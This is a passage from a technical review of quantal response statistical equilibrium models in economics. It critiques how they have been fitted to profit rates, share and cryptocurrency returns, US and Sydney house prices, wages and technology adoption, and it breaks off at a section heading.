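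Scharfenaker and Foley instead plotted the posterior of each parameter with the other three fixed at their best values. Such plots can understate the uncertainty, because a change in one parameter can often offset a change in another. If the posterior is roughly normal and T and γ have a correlation of 0.9, fixing γ shrinks the apparent range of T to less than half its true width.

Using the full number of observations as N is also a problem when they are not independent, because it makes the estimates look too precise. Foley and Scharfenaker assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. But a firm that was very profitable in 1974 is likely to be profitable in 1975, so the full data set contains much less information than the same number of independent observations would. Fitting each year separately avoids counting the same firm repeatedly, although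 firms in the same industry still share good and bad years.

### Testing for a single equilibrium

Before fitting any model, Citera and De Pretis tested whether share and cryptocurrency indices were stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour did not drift over time. The null hypothesis of the augmented Dickey-Fuller test is that a series wanders without returning to any level, while that of the KPSS test is that the series is stationary around a steady trend. For the S&P 500 index of large American companies, both tests indicated stationarity in windows of up to 100 trading days. They gave no comparable result for the cryptocurrency index.

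They then tested whether the series were reversible in time. A film of a gas in equilibrium looks the same run backwards, but a chart of an index that climbs for months and crashes in a week does not. One of their four tests checks whether adjustment differs above and below the equilibrium. Another translates the series into symbols and checks for patterns that change when time is reversed. The other two turn the series into a network, linking two days if no value between them blocks the line of sight, and compare the links that point forwards with those that point backwards.

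On this basis Citera and De Pretis chose windows of 80 days for shares and 120 for cryptocurrencies, near the border between lengths that looked reversible and those that did not. The tests give only modest support for this choice. They apply to an index, but the model describes the spread of returns across individual assets, which can double while the index stays steady. A short window also gives a test little data for detecting irreversibility. A more direct check would be to split each window in half and compare the two histograms of returns.

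For company accounts, the obvious check is to fit each year separately and see whether the parameters change. Scharfenaker reports in his 2020 survey that he and Semieniuk needed two curves for 1962–2014, a symmetric Laplace for the earlier years and an asymmetric one for the later "neoliberal" period. A single curve fitted to all the years would not describe either period.

Pooling data from different markets can also produce a misleadingly good fit. If profit rates are normally distributed within every market, but the variances differ between markets and follow an exponential distribution, the pooled data follow a Laplace distribution exactly. An analyst who fitted a QRSE to them would estimate T at zero and conclude that firms respond perfectly to profits, although no single market had a Laplace distribution. Scharfenaker and Semieniuk found the same shape within industries, which makes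 this explanation less likely but does not rule out variation among firms in the same industry.

### What T implies about entry

With a fitted T, an analyst can calculate how strongly entry responds to profit. At μ, the probability of entry rises at a rate of 1/(4T) per unit of profit. If T were 5 percentage points, an increase in profit of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would raise the share of firms entering by 0.05 percentage points.

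T also sets the range of profit rates over which firms are undecided. The probability of entry is P at the profit rate μ + T ln(P/(1 − P)), so it rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the profit rate goes from μ − 2.2T to μ + 2.2T. With a T of 5 points, this range is 22 points wide. If T were 1 point, it would be 4.4 points wide, and a firm earning 5 points above μ would almost certainly enter.

### Judging a fit of 97 per cent

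Scharfenaker and Foley report that their curve captures about 97 per cent of the information in the observed distribution, and call the two nearly indistinguishable. This percentage is one minus the information distinguishability, 1 − exp(−D), which is 0.03 here, so D is also about 0.03. Citera and De Pretis report the information distinguishability itself, so values close to zero in their tables indicate a good fit.

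The full data set averages about 5,400 firms per year. Suppose the 1975 sample has 3,000. The model's log-likelihood is then 3,000 × 0.03, or about 90, below that of a curve that matches every bin exactly. Even the true curve would fall somewhat short, because it would miss the random bumps in the sample. With 50 bins and four fitted parameters, these bumps account for a shortfall of about 22 on average, and a standard test would reject the model at anything above 31, so a shortfall of 90 is a clear failure.

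How good a given percentage is depends on the sample size. With 300 firms, chance alone would leave a gap of about 7 per cent, so 97 per cent would be surprisingly good. Scharfenaker's survey cites a study by Paulo dos Santos and Jangho Yang that used a European database of more than 20 million enterprises. Their curve, a double stretched exponential, captured 99.1 per cent of the information, which leaves a shortfall of about 9,000 for every million firms.

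Wider bins also raise the percentage, because merging bins can only lower the relative entropy. With a single bin, every model would score 100 per cent.

The table shows the best scores that some deliberately wrong curves can get when the true distribution is known. The QRSE in the table is the symmetric one from the previous section, with T = 1 and γ = 1.

| True distribution | Fitted curve | Relative entropy | Information captured | Shortfall with 3,000 firms |
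|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Normal | 0.072 | 93.0% | 217 |
| QRSE, T = γ = 1 | Normal | 0.034 | 96.6% | 103 |
| QRSE, T = γ = 1 | Laplace | 0.014 | 98.7% | 41 |

A normal curve captures 93 per cent of the information in Laplace data, although their peaks and tails are obviously different. So the scale is useful only from the low nineties upwards.

The last row matters most for anyone interested in behaviour. A Laplace curve describes firms that respond perfectly to profits, whereas in the true distribution 27 per cent of the firms at one unit above μ are leaving. The relative entropy between the two distributions is 0.014, less than half the 0.03 between the 1975 data and their best-fitting QRSE. So something the model omits affects the curve more than this difference in T would, and part of that effect may be included in the estimate of T.

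With several thousand observations, nearly every simple model fails an exact test, so failure alone is not a reason to discard one. The analyst should find out where the misfit lies, ideally by plotting the data and the curve on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the model predicts 10 firms with very large losses and the data contain 40, those 30 extra firms account for about 25 of the 90 units of misfit. Whether this matters depends on whether firms close to failing make the kind of entry and exit decisions the model describes. Another check is to fit the curve to one year and see how well it predicts the next.

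### Rival accounts of profit rates

Scharfenaker and Semieniuk's Laplace curve has two parameters, and they fitted it to data from the same 24,000 firms. Alfarano, Milaković and colleagues (2012), in *A Statistical Equilibrium Model of Competitive Firms*, used a more flexible curve with three, the Subbotin distribution:

$$f[x] \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big|\frac{x-m}{\sigma}\Big|^{\alpha}\Big)$$

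Here m is the centre, σ the scale and α the shape. The curve is a Laplace distribution when α is 1 and a normal distribution when α is 2.

The data cover 623 American non-bank companies that were present in every year from 1980 to 2006. Pooling all 16,821 observations gave a centre of 9.5 per cent and a shape of 0.94 ± 0.01, and this shape estimate excludes an exact Laplace distribution. Separate estimates for each year were consistent with a Laplace shape in 20 of the 27 years, so pooling did not create the sharp peak.

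The companies in this sample were survivors, chosen from 9,025. In a preliminary analysis of all 9,025, the distribution was highly asymmetric, with more firms below the centre than above it, and Alfarano and colleagues remark that it is easier to fail than to succeed for long.

The Subbotin distribution also maximizes entropy, with the average of |x − m|^α held fixed. Alfarano and colleagues wrote that the maximum entropy principle is little help in interpreting α and σ economically. They therefore proposed a process in which random shocks move each firm's profit rate while competition pulls it back towards m. The pull is equally strong at any distance from m when α is 1, and gets stronger with distance when α is larger.

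Scharfenaker blames their constraint, not maximum entropy. When a constraint comes from economic theory, its multiplier has a clear meaning as a shadow price, but there is no evident economic reason for competition to fix the average of |x − m|^0.94. He suspects that the constraint was chosen to produce a curve already selected, as in his own earlier Laplace model. He also objects that the 2012 paper confuses the movement of capital between markets with the birth and death of companies in a database, since a large company can leave one market for another without disappearing from the records.

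He also objects to the random process, which requires every firm, given enough time, to pass through the same distribution of profit rates that all firms have at one moment. He doubts that firms with different histories do so.

The first objection is persuasive against the entropy derivation but less so against the model as a whole. Alfarano and colleagues interpret α economically, as an overall measure of competitive pressure, but they get this interpretation from the random process. That process also yields a prediction that a QRSE does not. If the pull toward the average is constant, a firm 20 points above the average should lose as many points per year, on average, as a firm 5 points above it. Ordinary company accounts follow the same firms over time, so they can be used to test both this prediction and Scharfenaker's doubt about the firms' histories.

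Weber (2023) reports in *Asymmetric Perception of Firm Entry and Exit* that the Subbotin and QRSE models both fit the data well. Choosing between them requires fitting both to the same firms and bins, with a penalty for extra parameters. A common penalty is half the logarithm of the number of firms for each parameter, or about 4 units of log-likelihood with 3,000 firms. A four-parameter QRSE then has to beat a two-parameter Laplace curve by more than 8 units, a difference of only 0.0027 in relative entropy. A reported fit of 97 per cent for one model is not enough to choose between them without the corresponding figure for the other.

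### When the parameters cannot be separated

Near the normal limit, the variance is T/γ, so T and γ can rise together with little effect on the curve, and the data determine little beyond their ratio. Suppose that profit rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. A QRSE with T = 5 and γ = 5 fits, and so does one with T = 10 and γ close to 10. Firms respond about twice as strongly to profits in the first, but it would take about 50,000 firms for the two fits to differ by one unit of log-likelihood. The posterior for T then depends mostly on the prior, so it is worth refitting with a different prior, such as one that is flat in the logarithm of T.

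A search for the best-fitting T can also stop at the wrong value. Suppose the data follow the QRSE with T = γ = 1, and the analyst tries other values of T, choosing the best γ each time. The relative entropy is 0.02 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.06 at T = 0.1, but falls to 0.014 at T = 0. This happens because the model has a narrow central spike when T is small and positive, which vanishes at zero. A program that starts at T = 0.05 will therefore move towards zero and wrongly report that firms are perfectly attentive. Running the search from both high and low values of T reveals the error.

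Scharfenaker and Foley warn that data with several peaks may not identify the parameters either. Two peaks may come from two industries with different average profit rates, which the analyst should fit separately, or from a single market. In Weber's version of the model, entering and leaving can have different temperatures, and one of his examples has two peaks with a single threshold. The analyst cannot tell from a histogram alone which explanation is right, and has to check which firms are in each peak.

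### The missing record of actions

The main weakness is that the model is fitted without any observed decisions, and better profit data would not fix this. The estimated entry and exit probabilities follow from the assumptions and the fitted curve. Neither Scharfenaker and Foley nor Citera and De Pretis compare inferred actions with recorded ones. Citera and De Pretis calculate how often investors buy and sell by integrating the fitted joint distribution over returns.

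Weber's model shows how much room this leaves. He argues that firms decide separately whether to enter and whether to leave, so that a firm can also do nothing. When the two decisions have the same threshold and temperature, his formula for the distribution of profit rates is the ordinary QRSE formula. The implied behaviour is quite different:

| Profit rate | Ordinary QRSE: enter / exit | Weber: enter / exit / neither |
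|---|---|---|
| At μ | 50% / 50% | 25% / 25% / 50% |
| T above μ | 73% / 27% | 53% / 7% / 39% |

An analyst with perfect data on profits could not choose between these columns. Weber's account seems closer to how firms behave, since most of them stay where they are in most years. But he presents no fitted data, and says that entry and exit "cannot and are not observed".

Even the labels for the actions come from the theory. In Citera and De Pretis's model, investors tend to sell when returns are high, and selling pushes returns down. Swapping "buy" and "sell" throughout the model would give the same fitted curve. The paper contains both versions, since its formula for the odds of buying rises with returns, but the probability of buying in its choice probabilities falls.

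Scharfenaker suggests that entry and exit might be unobservable in principle, because company accounts do not follow capital between lines of business and the relevant "market" is hard to define. That may be true of profit rates, but it is less convincing elsewhere. Exchanges record every trade, and analysts can often tell whether the buyer or the seller initiated it. *Labor Market Segmentation and Immigrant Competition* infers workers' moves from American household data, but some household surveys interview the same people repeatedly and could show who changed jobs. In a laboratory market, an experimenter could record every decision.

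To test the model, an analyst would estimate T and μ from outcomes alone, then sort the recorded decisions by outcome and calculate the share of entries in each band. If the estimated T were 5 points, about 73 per cent of decisions at 5 points above μ should be entries, and about 88 per cent at 10 points above.

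## Results for shares, cryptocurrencies, housing, wages and technology

Researchers have applied the QRSE model to several other markets, again without comparing the inferred decisions with recorded ones. The model requires two actions. One becomes more likely as the outcome rises and then pushes the outcome down, as entry does with profit rates. The other becomes more likely as the outcome falls and then pushes it up.

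| Market | Outcome | Action that pushes it down | Action that pushes it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, cryptocurrencies | Rate of return | Selling | Buying |
| Housing | Monthly growth in a city's house prices | Selling | Buying |
| Labour | Weekly wage | Entering a line of work | Leaving it |
| Technology | Rate at which a firm cuts its costs | Adopting a new technique | Not adopting it |

### US shares since 1926

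Scharfenaker used monthly prices for all exchange-traded American shares from 1926 to 2018 (3,533,145 observations) and fitted a curve to each year's returns. The model treats each share as a small market. An investor compares the share's rate of return with μ, an estimate of how fast its underlying value is growing, and tends to sell if the return is higher and buy if it is lower.

The estimates of T are low but above zero in every year. They tend to rise before recessions and fall back afterwards. Scharfenaker suggests this may be because heavy trading in booms makes investors less attentive. The gap δ also widens before downturns, and in the model a wider gap means weaker feedback. The expectation gap ζ fluctuates around zero and tends to peak before a recession, so he writes that it "appears a leading indicator for recessions" and may measure speculation.

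He did not test this out of sample. The evidence is a chart of the yearly estimates with recessions marked. The United States had about 15 recessions in those 92 years, or one every six years, so any series that rises and falls every few years will have a peak before most of them. A proper test would choose a threshold for ζ from the early decades, then count the later recessions it caught and the false alarms it raised, using only estimates available at the time. The estimate for 2007, for example, uses data up to the end of December, so it was not available before the recession that began that month.

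The test would also need to compare ζ with the skewness of returns, which can be calculated without a model. A positive ζ goes with a longer left tail, so the finding is roughly that returns across shares become negatively skewed before recessions. If skewness predicts recessions just as well, the behavioural interpretation adds nothing to the forecast. Share prices are already part of the Conference Board's standard index of leading indicators.

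Scharfenaker also infers that investors are far more likely to buy than to sell in the run-up to a recession. This isn't separate evidence of exuberance, because the model calculates the proportion of buyers from μ, T and the fitted curve. With T = γ = 1, raising ζ from 0 to 2 raises that proportion from 50 to 69 per cent. The model also doesn't specify what the proportion measures. Every purchase of a share is also a sale, so 69 per cent buyers must mean either that 69 per cent of investors want to buy or that 69 per cent place the order that triggers the trade.

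### S&P 500 companies against cryptocurrencies

Citera and De Pretis fitted the same model to daily returns from 2017 to 2022 for the companies in the S&P 500 and for 46 cryptocurrencies. They estimated the parameters in rolling windows of 80 days for shares and 120 for cryptocurrencies, and averaged the results separately for rising ("bull") and falling ("bear") markets. All figures except the measure of fit are in per cent per day, with standard deviations across windows in brackets.

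| | Information captured | T | Expectation gap ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, bull | 99% | 1.06 (0.39) | 0.47 (0.51) |
| S&P 500, bear | 99% | 1.38 (0.38) | 0.14 (0.48) |
| Cryptocurrencies, bull | 86% | 2.20 (1.53) | −0.09 (1.80) |
| Cryptocurrencies, bear | 87% | 2.33 (0.69) | 0.80 (1.11) |

The model fits cryptocurrencies badly, since even a normal curve fitted to Laplace data captures 93 per cent. Citera and De Pretis attribute the difference to the smaller sample. Each window holds 46 × 120 = 5,520 observations. With 50 bins, chance alone would produce a misfit this large only if these were equivalent to about 150 independent observations. That is possible, since cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, but the estimates from each window would then be rough.

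They conclude that cryptocurrency investors behave more randomly than share investors, because their T is about twice as high. But T is in units of return, and daily cryptocurrency returns have a standard deviation of 8.56 per cent, four times the 2.11 per cent for shares. Relative to how much returns vary, the cryptocurrency investors in the model are more decisive. Using the bull-market estimates, an investor who sees a return one standard deviation above μ sells with probability 0.98 in the cryptocurrency market and 0.88 in the share market.

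Citera and De Pretis claim that the cryptocurrency market is more efficient than the stock market, because ζ averaged 0.27 per cent a day for cryptocurrencies and 0.42 per cent for shares over the whole period. They argue that in an efficient market expectations are correct and ζ is zero, so the market with the smaller average is closer to efficiency.

The reported standard deviations are too large to support this. The rolling windows overlap, and six years contain only about 18 separate windows for each market. Combining the bull and bear figures gives standard deviations of about 1.6 for cryptocurrencies and 0.5 for shares, and therefore standard errors of about 0.4 and 0.1. The averages differ by 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

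The average is also the wrong statistic, since large positive and negative gaps cancel. The typical size of the gap (its root mean square) is about 1.6 per cent a day for cryptocurrencies and 0.7 for shares, which reverses the ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation of returns gives 0.19 for cryptocurrencies and 0.32 for shares, which reverses it again. The ranking therefore depends on the units, and the paper gives no reason to prefer one of them.

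Two other problems would remain even with precise estimates. One is that the sample contains only cryptocurrencies that lasted through the period. Many others collapsed, and leaving them out removes some of the worst returns, which lowers ζ. The other is the definition of efficiency. The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect available information, so investors cannot reliably profit from it. It doesn't require returns to be symmetric across assets. If most companies gain a little and a few go bankrupt, returns are negatively skewed and ζ is positive, even if nobody could have known which companies would fail.

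### Negative feedback in a market with bubbles

In a bubble, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further. Citera and De Pretis acknowledge that this makes negative feedback questionable in financial markets. They defend it by arguing that a trading strategy becomes less profitable as more people adopt it, which pulls returns back towards a conventional level.

The QRSE model can't represent positive feedback. If investors bought shares with high returns and sold those with low returns, the average return would be higher for buyers than for sellers. The gap in the competition constraint would then be negative, so an upper limit on it would not restrain the spread of returns. A QRSE model fitted to data from a bubble will therefore always show negative feedback, though it may be weak.

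The model describes the spread of returns across assets, not their general level. A bubble that adds 5 percentage points to every cryptocurrency's daily return raises both the centre ξ and the indifference point μ by 5 points, and leaves T, γ and the gap ζ unchanged. Negative feedback between assets is therefore compatible with positive feedback in the market as a whole, but the model does not explain the bubble.

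Studies that don't use this model have found that whether individual shares have negative feedback depends on the period over which returns are measured. Narasimhan Jegadeesh reported in 1990 that American shares with high returns in one month tended to have lower returns in the next. He and Sheridan Titman reported in 1993 that shares that had done well over three to twelve months tended to keep doing well over the next three to twelve. The 1990 result is at least compatible with a model of short-term returns, but the 1993 result is hard to reconcile with Scharfenaker's model, which uses returns averaged over a year.

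### US house prices, 2000–2015

House prices are an obvious case to check for a failure of feedback. In *Dynamics of the US Housing Market*, Ömer (2018) fitted the original model to monthly inflation-adjusted price growth, using the Case-Shiller index for 20 large cities and a Freddie Mac index for 367 metropolitan areas and Washington, DC. In the model, sellers prefer cities where prices are growing faster than they expected, and buyers prefer cities where prices are growing more slowly. Ömer pooled the data within six periods, chosen by looking at how the distribution changed.

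In the table, the first number in each cell comes from the 20 cities and the second from the larger index. The feedback column gives the multiplier on the competition constraint.

| Period | Average growth, % a month | μ, % a month | T | Feedback | Share selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–03 | 0.39 / 0.30 | −1.07 / −1.64 | 1.82 / 0.94 | 4.4 / 10.1 | 68% / 88% |
| 2004–06 | 0.35 / 0.41 | −0.62 / −4.70 | 1.47 / 2.50 | 1.5 / 10.0 | 64% / 88% |
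| Jan 2007–Jun 2008 | −1.83 / −0.55 | 1.36 / 2.79 | 1.25 / 0.93 | 6.2 / 13.3 | 9% / 4% |
| Jul 2008–2009 | −0.47 / −0.42 | 0.52 / −0.35 | 1.29 / 0.86 | 0.8 / 1.7 | 36% / 49% |
| 2010–12 | −0.15 / −0.17 | −0.60 / −5.17 | 0.70 / 1.95 | 0.9 / 10.7 | 60% / 92% |
| 2013–15 | 0.57 / 0.37 | −0.83 / −4.09 | 1.74 / 2.05 | 3.2 / 11.1 | 68% / 89% |

The fitted curves capture 96 to 99 per cent of the information. Ömer concludes that feedback weakened in 2004–06, so sales no longer restrained prices and a bubble formed. In the crash, owners still expected prices to rise and refused to sell, and the market froze.

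The multiplier falls from 4.4 to 1.5 in the 20-city index but only from 10.1 to 10.0 in the larger index. Only the 20-city index therefore shows feedback weakening, although Ömer says both do. Between the same two periods, T falls in one index and more than doubles in the other. The main explanation of the bubble is weaker feedback, so it depends on which index one trusts.

Some estimates are hard to accept. The μ of −4.7 per cent a month for 2004–06 implies that, at the height of the boom, the typical participant was undecided between buying and selling when prices were falling at an annual rate of 44 per cent. Ömer interprets a negative μ as a sign of a speculative market, but in the larger index μ is most negative in 2010–12, when prices were still falling slowly.

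The likely reason is that the data do not pin μ down. With the 2004–06 estimates for the larger index, at a growth rate of 2 per cent, the competition constraint subtracts 17.5 from the exponent of the curve and the constraint on the average adds 15.8. When two large terms nearly cancel, quite different pairs of them can produce almost the same curve. (The 20-city sample has a further weakness. Its 18-month crash period contains only 360 observations, and growth in a city in one month is a good guide to growth in the next.)

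The inferred decisions conflict with records of the number of homes for sale. According to the model, between 4 and 9 per cent of participants were selling in 2007 and early 2008, and Ömer describes a market frozen by a lack of supply. But the number of American homes for sale was close to a record, and by 2008 it would have taken about ten months to sell them all at the rate they were selling. The market was short of buyers. The model implies the opposite because it assumes that falling prices attract buyers, so most people must want to buy in a period when most prices fall.

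Ömer warns that an equilibrium model may not work well in a crash, and that the choice of bins may affect the estimates. The assumption about feedback is a problem in the boom as well, because Ömer describes 2000–2005 as apparently a positive feedback loop. Ömer also notes that house prices persist in the short run, which is the horizon of monthly data, and return to the mean only in the long run.

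### Wages of native and immigrant workers

Labour markets suit the theory better, since workers who enter a line of work add to the supply of labour there, which tends to lower pay. In *Labor Market Segmentation and Immigrant Competition*, Noé Wiener applied the model to weekly wages in US census data from 1970 to 2000 and in a household survey for 2007–2011, with samples of 1.4 to 5.4 million people. In the model, workers enter segments of the labour market where pay is high and leave those where it is low. Each ethnic group has its own μ and T, but all share the same feedback because they compete in the same overall market.

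The simple symmetric model predicts that many people earn negative wages. To fix this, Wiener tried cutting the curve off at zero and, separately, allowing entry and exit to have different effects on wages. Both versions fit much better, generally capturing at least 95 per cent of the information, and Wiener chose the second because its parameters have economic meaning. The second version fits Hispanic and white immigrants poorly in 2000 and 2010, and its estimation failed for white immigrant women in 2010.

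To compare the groups, Wiener calculated the weekly wage above which 95 per cent of workers would enter a segment. In the formula this is μ + 1.47T. The figures for men, in 1999 dollars, are:

| Group | 1970 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic immigrants | 1,040 | 615 |
| Black natives | 1,058 | 722 |
| Hispanic natives | 1,230 | 1,115 |
| White natives | about 1,660 | about 1,660 |
| White immigrants | 1,670 | 2,710 |

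Wiener concludes that Hispanic and Black immigrants increasingly compete within a narrow band of low wages, while white natives are increasingly shielded from competition with everyone except white immigrants. Taken literally, though, the threshold of 615 dollars means that nearly all Hispanic immigrant men would enter any line of work that paid more than that, including well-paid jobs, if they could get them. The low threshold reflects low wages, and Wiener accepts that the group parameters may reflect both willingness to enter a segment and access to it.

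They may also reflect skill. A surgeon and a cleaner earn different wages mainly because cleaners cannot become surgeons by changing jobs, and the model does not account for this. A group that contains both will have widely spread wages and so a high T. White immigrants were probably such a group by 2010, which would explain their high threshold and the poor fit.

The estimates for the whole market have a similar weakness. Wiener finds that leaving a segment affects wages more than entering one does, and that the effect of entry declined in the late twentieth century, so that the labour market became less competitive. In this version of the model, the strength of entry is the rate at which the right tail of the curve thins out. Wages have a long right tail, which grew longer as inequality rose, so the estimated effect of entry had to be weak and declining. Wiener points out that the opposite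 error is also possible, because unions compress wages and the model's estimates would then wrongly indicate intense competition.

### Cost-saving technology in European firms

Yang (2018), in *A Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium Model of Induced Technical Change*, studied how firms decide whether to adopt new techniques, using about 1.6 million yearly observations of firms in the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Sweden between 2006 and 2013. The outcome is the rate of cost reduction, which is the sum of labour and capital productivity growth, each weighted by its share of costs. If labour is 70 per cent of a firm's costs, a 5 per cent rise in labour productivity with a 2 per cent fall in capital productivity cuts costs by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.9 per cent.

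A firm is more likely to adopt a technique that promises a larger saving. The parameter μ is the saving at which a firm is as likely to adopt as not, which Yang calls a premium that firms require. Adoption in turn affects wages and the cost of capital. When firms adopt labour-saving techniques, they need fewer workers, so labour becomes cheaper relative to capital and saving labour is worth less.

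For British firms in 2011, the curve captures 99.6 per cent of the information. In all seven countries, μ rose sharply during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, T also rose, and feedback weakened. Yang concludes that firms became more reluctant to adopt new techniques and less certain about which ones would be profitable.

The measured outcome fits this account loosely. Suppose a firm's sales fall in a recession, so that its wages and profits together drop by 10 per cent while it keeps the same workers and machines. Both productivities then fall by 10 per cent, so the formula gives a cost increase of 10 per cent. The model treats this as the saving available when the firm chose its technology, although the firm made no such choice. In a crisis, shocks to sales vary a lot between firms, which spreads out the distribution. A higher T widens the middle of the distribution and weaker feedback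 widens its tails, so the shocks alone could produce both changes in the estimates.

The feedback hardly enters the data either. Yang calculates cost reduction at constant wages and profit rates, so a change in factor prices can affect the result only through the weights. If cheaper labour reduced its share of costs from 70 to 60 per cent, a very large change, the saving in the example would fall only from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent. The data run from −100 to 100 per cent, even after Yang removed about a tenth of them as extreme. A feedback this small can't be what limits the spread of such a distribution.

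### Unemployment as a statistical equilibrium

Scharfenaker and Foley's *The Neutrality of Money Reconsidered* (2023) extends the framework to a labor market with two kinds of agent. Workers accept or turn down a job at a given wage, employers offer it or don't, and each side follows the logit rule with its own indifference wage and temperature. A hire requires both an offer and an acceptance, so its probability at any wage is the product of their probabilities. The predicted wage distribution is proportional to the product of two QRSE curves, one for each side.

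Unemployment is 4.5 per cent when workers are indifferent at a wage of 0.5, employers are indifferent at 1.5, both temperatures are 0.5 and jobs last four years on average. When a fall in demand lowers the employers' indifference wage to 1, unemployment rises to 6.2 per cent. If workers then lower their expectations in proportion, it falls only to 5.5 per cent. It returns to 4.5 per cent once both temperatures and the scale of the market feedback have also fallen by a third. Scharfenaker and Foley conclude that a change in the money supply can have lasting effects if people adjust their idea of a normal wage but not their idea of a normal difference between wages. Scharfenaker and Foley (2025) repeat this conclusion in the journal article *Information and entropy in the labor market*.

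These illustrations use chosen numbers and are not fitted to data. The level of unemployment depends on the assumption that a worker and an employer meet once a month. If they met once a week, the same parameters would give 1.1 per cent.

The 2023 paper also misstates the share of unemployment that is involuntary, meaning that a worker would accept a job but no employer offers one. It reports about 25 per cent before the shock and 32.5 per cent after it, but recalculating the example shows that these are shares of all encounters, including those that end in a hire. Among encounters that fail because exactly one side is unwilling, the involuntary share is 50 per cent before the shock, as the symmetry of the example requires, and about 58 per cent after it.

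### Comparing the cases

The case for negative feedback is strongest where an action changes a specific supply, such as the capital in a line of business or the workers in an occupation, but the size of the feedback is uncertain even there. George Borjas estimated in 2003 that immigration substantially lowers the wages of competing workers. Gianmarco Ottaviano and Giovanni Peri found in 2012 that it mostly lowers the wages of earlier immigrants and has little effect on those of natives. Their finding fits Wiener's picture of a segmented market, and their evidence doesn't assume the QRSE model. Negative feedback is supported only over the long run for house prices and only over short periods for shares. The proposed feedback is nearly absent from the measured outcome for technology.

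The parameters are close to summary statistics. Citera and De Pretis report that for shares 1/γ almost exactly reproduces the standard deviation of returns across companies. They also find that δ moves inversely with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, and ζ moves inversely with skewness. They treat these relations as a sign that the model works, but the relations also mean that the parameters add little information beyond the three statistics. The shape of a symmetric QRSE depends only on γT, which is about 0.6 to 0.7 for shares and 0.3 to 0.4 for cryptocurrencies. The lower value corresponds to a sharper peak and heavier tails.

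Explanations of skewed curves also differ between markets. Studies of shares and houses attribute the skew to disappointed expectations. Wiener tried that explanation for wages, found that it implied near-universal entry at every positive wage, and attributed the skew to uneven feedback instead. This choice was sensible, but it was based on plausibility, and the wage data could not show which explanation was right.

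If T and ζ measured attention and expectations, one would hope for some agreement about how they behave around a downturn. There is very little:

| Study | T | Expectation gap ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Scharfenaker, US shares | Rises before recessions | Peaks before recessions |
| Citera and De Pretis, shares and cryptocurrencies | Drops just before bear markets | Falls before bear markets, then rises |
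| Ömer, 20 cities | Falls from 2000 to 2008 | Peaks during the crash |
| Ömer, 367 areas and Washington, DC | Rises before the crash, then falls | Peaks during the crash |
| Yang, European firms | Rises during the crisis | Rises during the crisis |

Some disagreement is natural, since recessions differ from bear markets and house buyers differ from firms. But the papers attribute a rising T to inattention in a boom or uncertainty in a crisis, and a falling T to panic among investors or optimism among home sellers. Explanations this flexible, chosen after the fact, could fit any movement in T.

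A model of this kind does more than describe its histogram only when it predicts something the histogram doesn't show. The housing estimates imply how many people wanted to sell, but the record of homes for sale contradicts them. The unemployment model offers the best opportunity for such a test, because the parameters that shape its wage distribution also determine unemployment and job vacancies. An analyst could estimate these parameters from wages alone for each year, then check whether predicted unemployment rises and falls with the official figures.

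## Adding agents' prior beliefs, with Sydney house prices as the test

The market studies described so far assume that people who learned nothing new would be equally likely to take either action. Evans and Prokopenko replaced this assumption with a prior belief, so people can start a year inclined to buy or sell because of what happened the year before. They fitted the model to 14 years of Sydney house prices.

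### What changes in the model

As in Ömer's study of American housing, sellers prefer areas where prices are growing fast and buyers prefer areas where they are growing slowly. At a growth rate of x, selling has payoff x − μ and buying has payoff −(x − μ). If p is the prior probability of selling, the choice rule is

$$f[\text{sell} \mid x] = \frac{p\,e^{(x-\mu)/T}}{p\,e^{(x-\mu)/T} + (1-p)\,e^{-(x-\mu)/T}}$$

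As in the single-agent rule with priors, T sets the penalty for moving away from the prior. Setting p to 0.5 gives back the original model. Evans and Prokopenko interpret T here as the difficulty of finding out how fast prices are growing in each area.

The rest of the derivation follows Scharfenaker and Foley's 2017 form. With κ for the multiplier on the average and γ for feedback strength, the distribution of growth rates is

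$$f[x] \propto \exp\Big(H(x) - \kappa x - \gamma x\,\big(f[\text{sell} \mid x] - f[\text{buy} \mid x]\big)\Big)$$

### Why the joint distribution still uses ordinary entropy

The agents' rule uses relative entropy, but H(x) in the second formula is still ordinary entropy. Evans and Prokopenko explain that the agent does the first calculation and the modeller does the second. The agent starts from a known prior, so it makes sense to measure how far the agent moves from it. Because the modeller has no record of decisions to start from, they choose the joint distribution with the highest entropy. Evans and Prokopenko suggest that minimising relative entropy could be worth trying when a modeller does have a target distribution.

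This choice affects what we can infer from the data. If the modeller also measured the joint distribution relative to the prior, the exponent would gain the term f[sell|x] ln(p/(1 − p)). This is equivalent to replacing x in the competition term with x − ln(p/(1 − p))/(2γ). With p = 0.8 and γ = 50, it would move the centre of competition by 1.4 percentage points. Ordinary entropy adds no such term, so the prior can affect the distribution of growth rates only through the choice rule.

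### Rolling priors

Evans and Prokopenko's main proposal is to take the prior from the model's results for the previous year. After fitting one year, they calculate the overall share of sellers by averaging f[sell|x] over the fitted distribution, and use that share as p for the next year. If the fitted share for 2010 is 70 per cent, then in 2011 people with a very high T would sell with probability 0.7 at any growth rate.

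The first year has no predecessor, so it gets a uniform prior. Nobody observed the shares, so a poor fit in one year also gives the next year a poor prior.

### Buying, holding and selling

Most homeowners neither buy nor sell in a given year. The model can include them by adding a third action, hold, with a payoff of zero. Under uniform priors, the three probabilities are equal at μ. Under other priors, the points of indifference can differ. Selling and holding are equally likely at μ − T ln(p[sell]/p[hold]), and buying and holding at μ + T ln(p[buy]/p[hold]).

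If the priors are 0.2 for buying, 0.7 for holding and 0.1 for selling, with μ at 2 per cent and T at 1 percentage point, holding is the most likely action when growth is between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent. Evans and Prokopenko note that Blackwell had already obtained separate thresholds by giving the model two indifference points instead of one. They did not fit the three-action version to data.

### The Sydney data and the five priors

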